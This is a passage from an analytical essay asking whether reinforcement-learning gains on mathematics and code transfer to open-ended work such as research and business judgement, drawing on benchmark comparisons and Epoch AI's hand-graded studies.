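If rewards for business strategy or legal advice are too slow or too unreliable, developers can train on other tasks and rely on transfer. Patel describes the AI companies' main research bet as the idea that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments should teach general habits, such as trying another approach after a failure or making progress on a vague goal for weeks. The model could then learn the details of an unfamiliar job while doing it.

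Zhao and colleagues provide some controlled evidence of transfer, because they compared the same model before and after training only on mathematics. With rewards based on reference answers, the model got better at predicting the output of programs but slightly worse at writing them, while the confidence reward improved both. Transfer therefore depends on the reward as well as on the training tasks. Better formatting and instruction-following may explain part of the gains, and neither test measures judgement on open-ended work.

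Training on forecasts of Polymarket events also improved the *AlphaBet* model on FutureX, a different set of forecasting questions. These two tasks are much more similar than algebra and legal advice.

### The case against

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weakness at writing and open-ended questions may be due to the lack of an imitation stage in its training rather than a failure of transfer.

Patel points to a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones. Patel argues that if skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, it is unlikely to carry over from office exercises to running a company. This is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because the remark was about how much text a model can handle, not its judgement. He regards how well skills transfer as an open empirical question.

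Current models have uneven abilities even across checkable tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Yet it completed 58.3% of the Thinkingbox tasks, while the older GPT-5.4 completed 65.4%. Great skill in mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee reliable work with a booking system. These comparisons can't show that mathematical training failed to help, since Astra might have done worse without it.

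### Work that people grade by hand

In an October 2026 study, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They note that ordinary benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks.

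In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

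The study can't show whether these weaknesses come from a lack of rewards for research judgement. The models differ in size, pretraining data and tools as well as in their rewards, and their developers also train them on human preferences and written criteria. A high score could therefore come from direct training on open-ended work, and a low one from missing context or poor tools. The study also tests only finished models, so it doesn't measure how much any stage of training changed them.

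The same problem affects evidence of rapid progress. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether a model's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The projects include architecture, video and data analysis, so the gain is not confined to mathematics and code. But better pretraining, tools and training on similar projects could each have contributed.

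To isolate transfer, researchers would have to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and the other with the same amount of computation on something else. People who didn't know which copy wrote each answer would then grade both on open-ended work. Repeating this with several models and amounts of training would show whether the benefit keeps growing or levels off.
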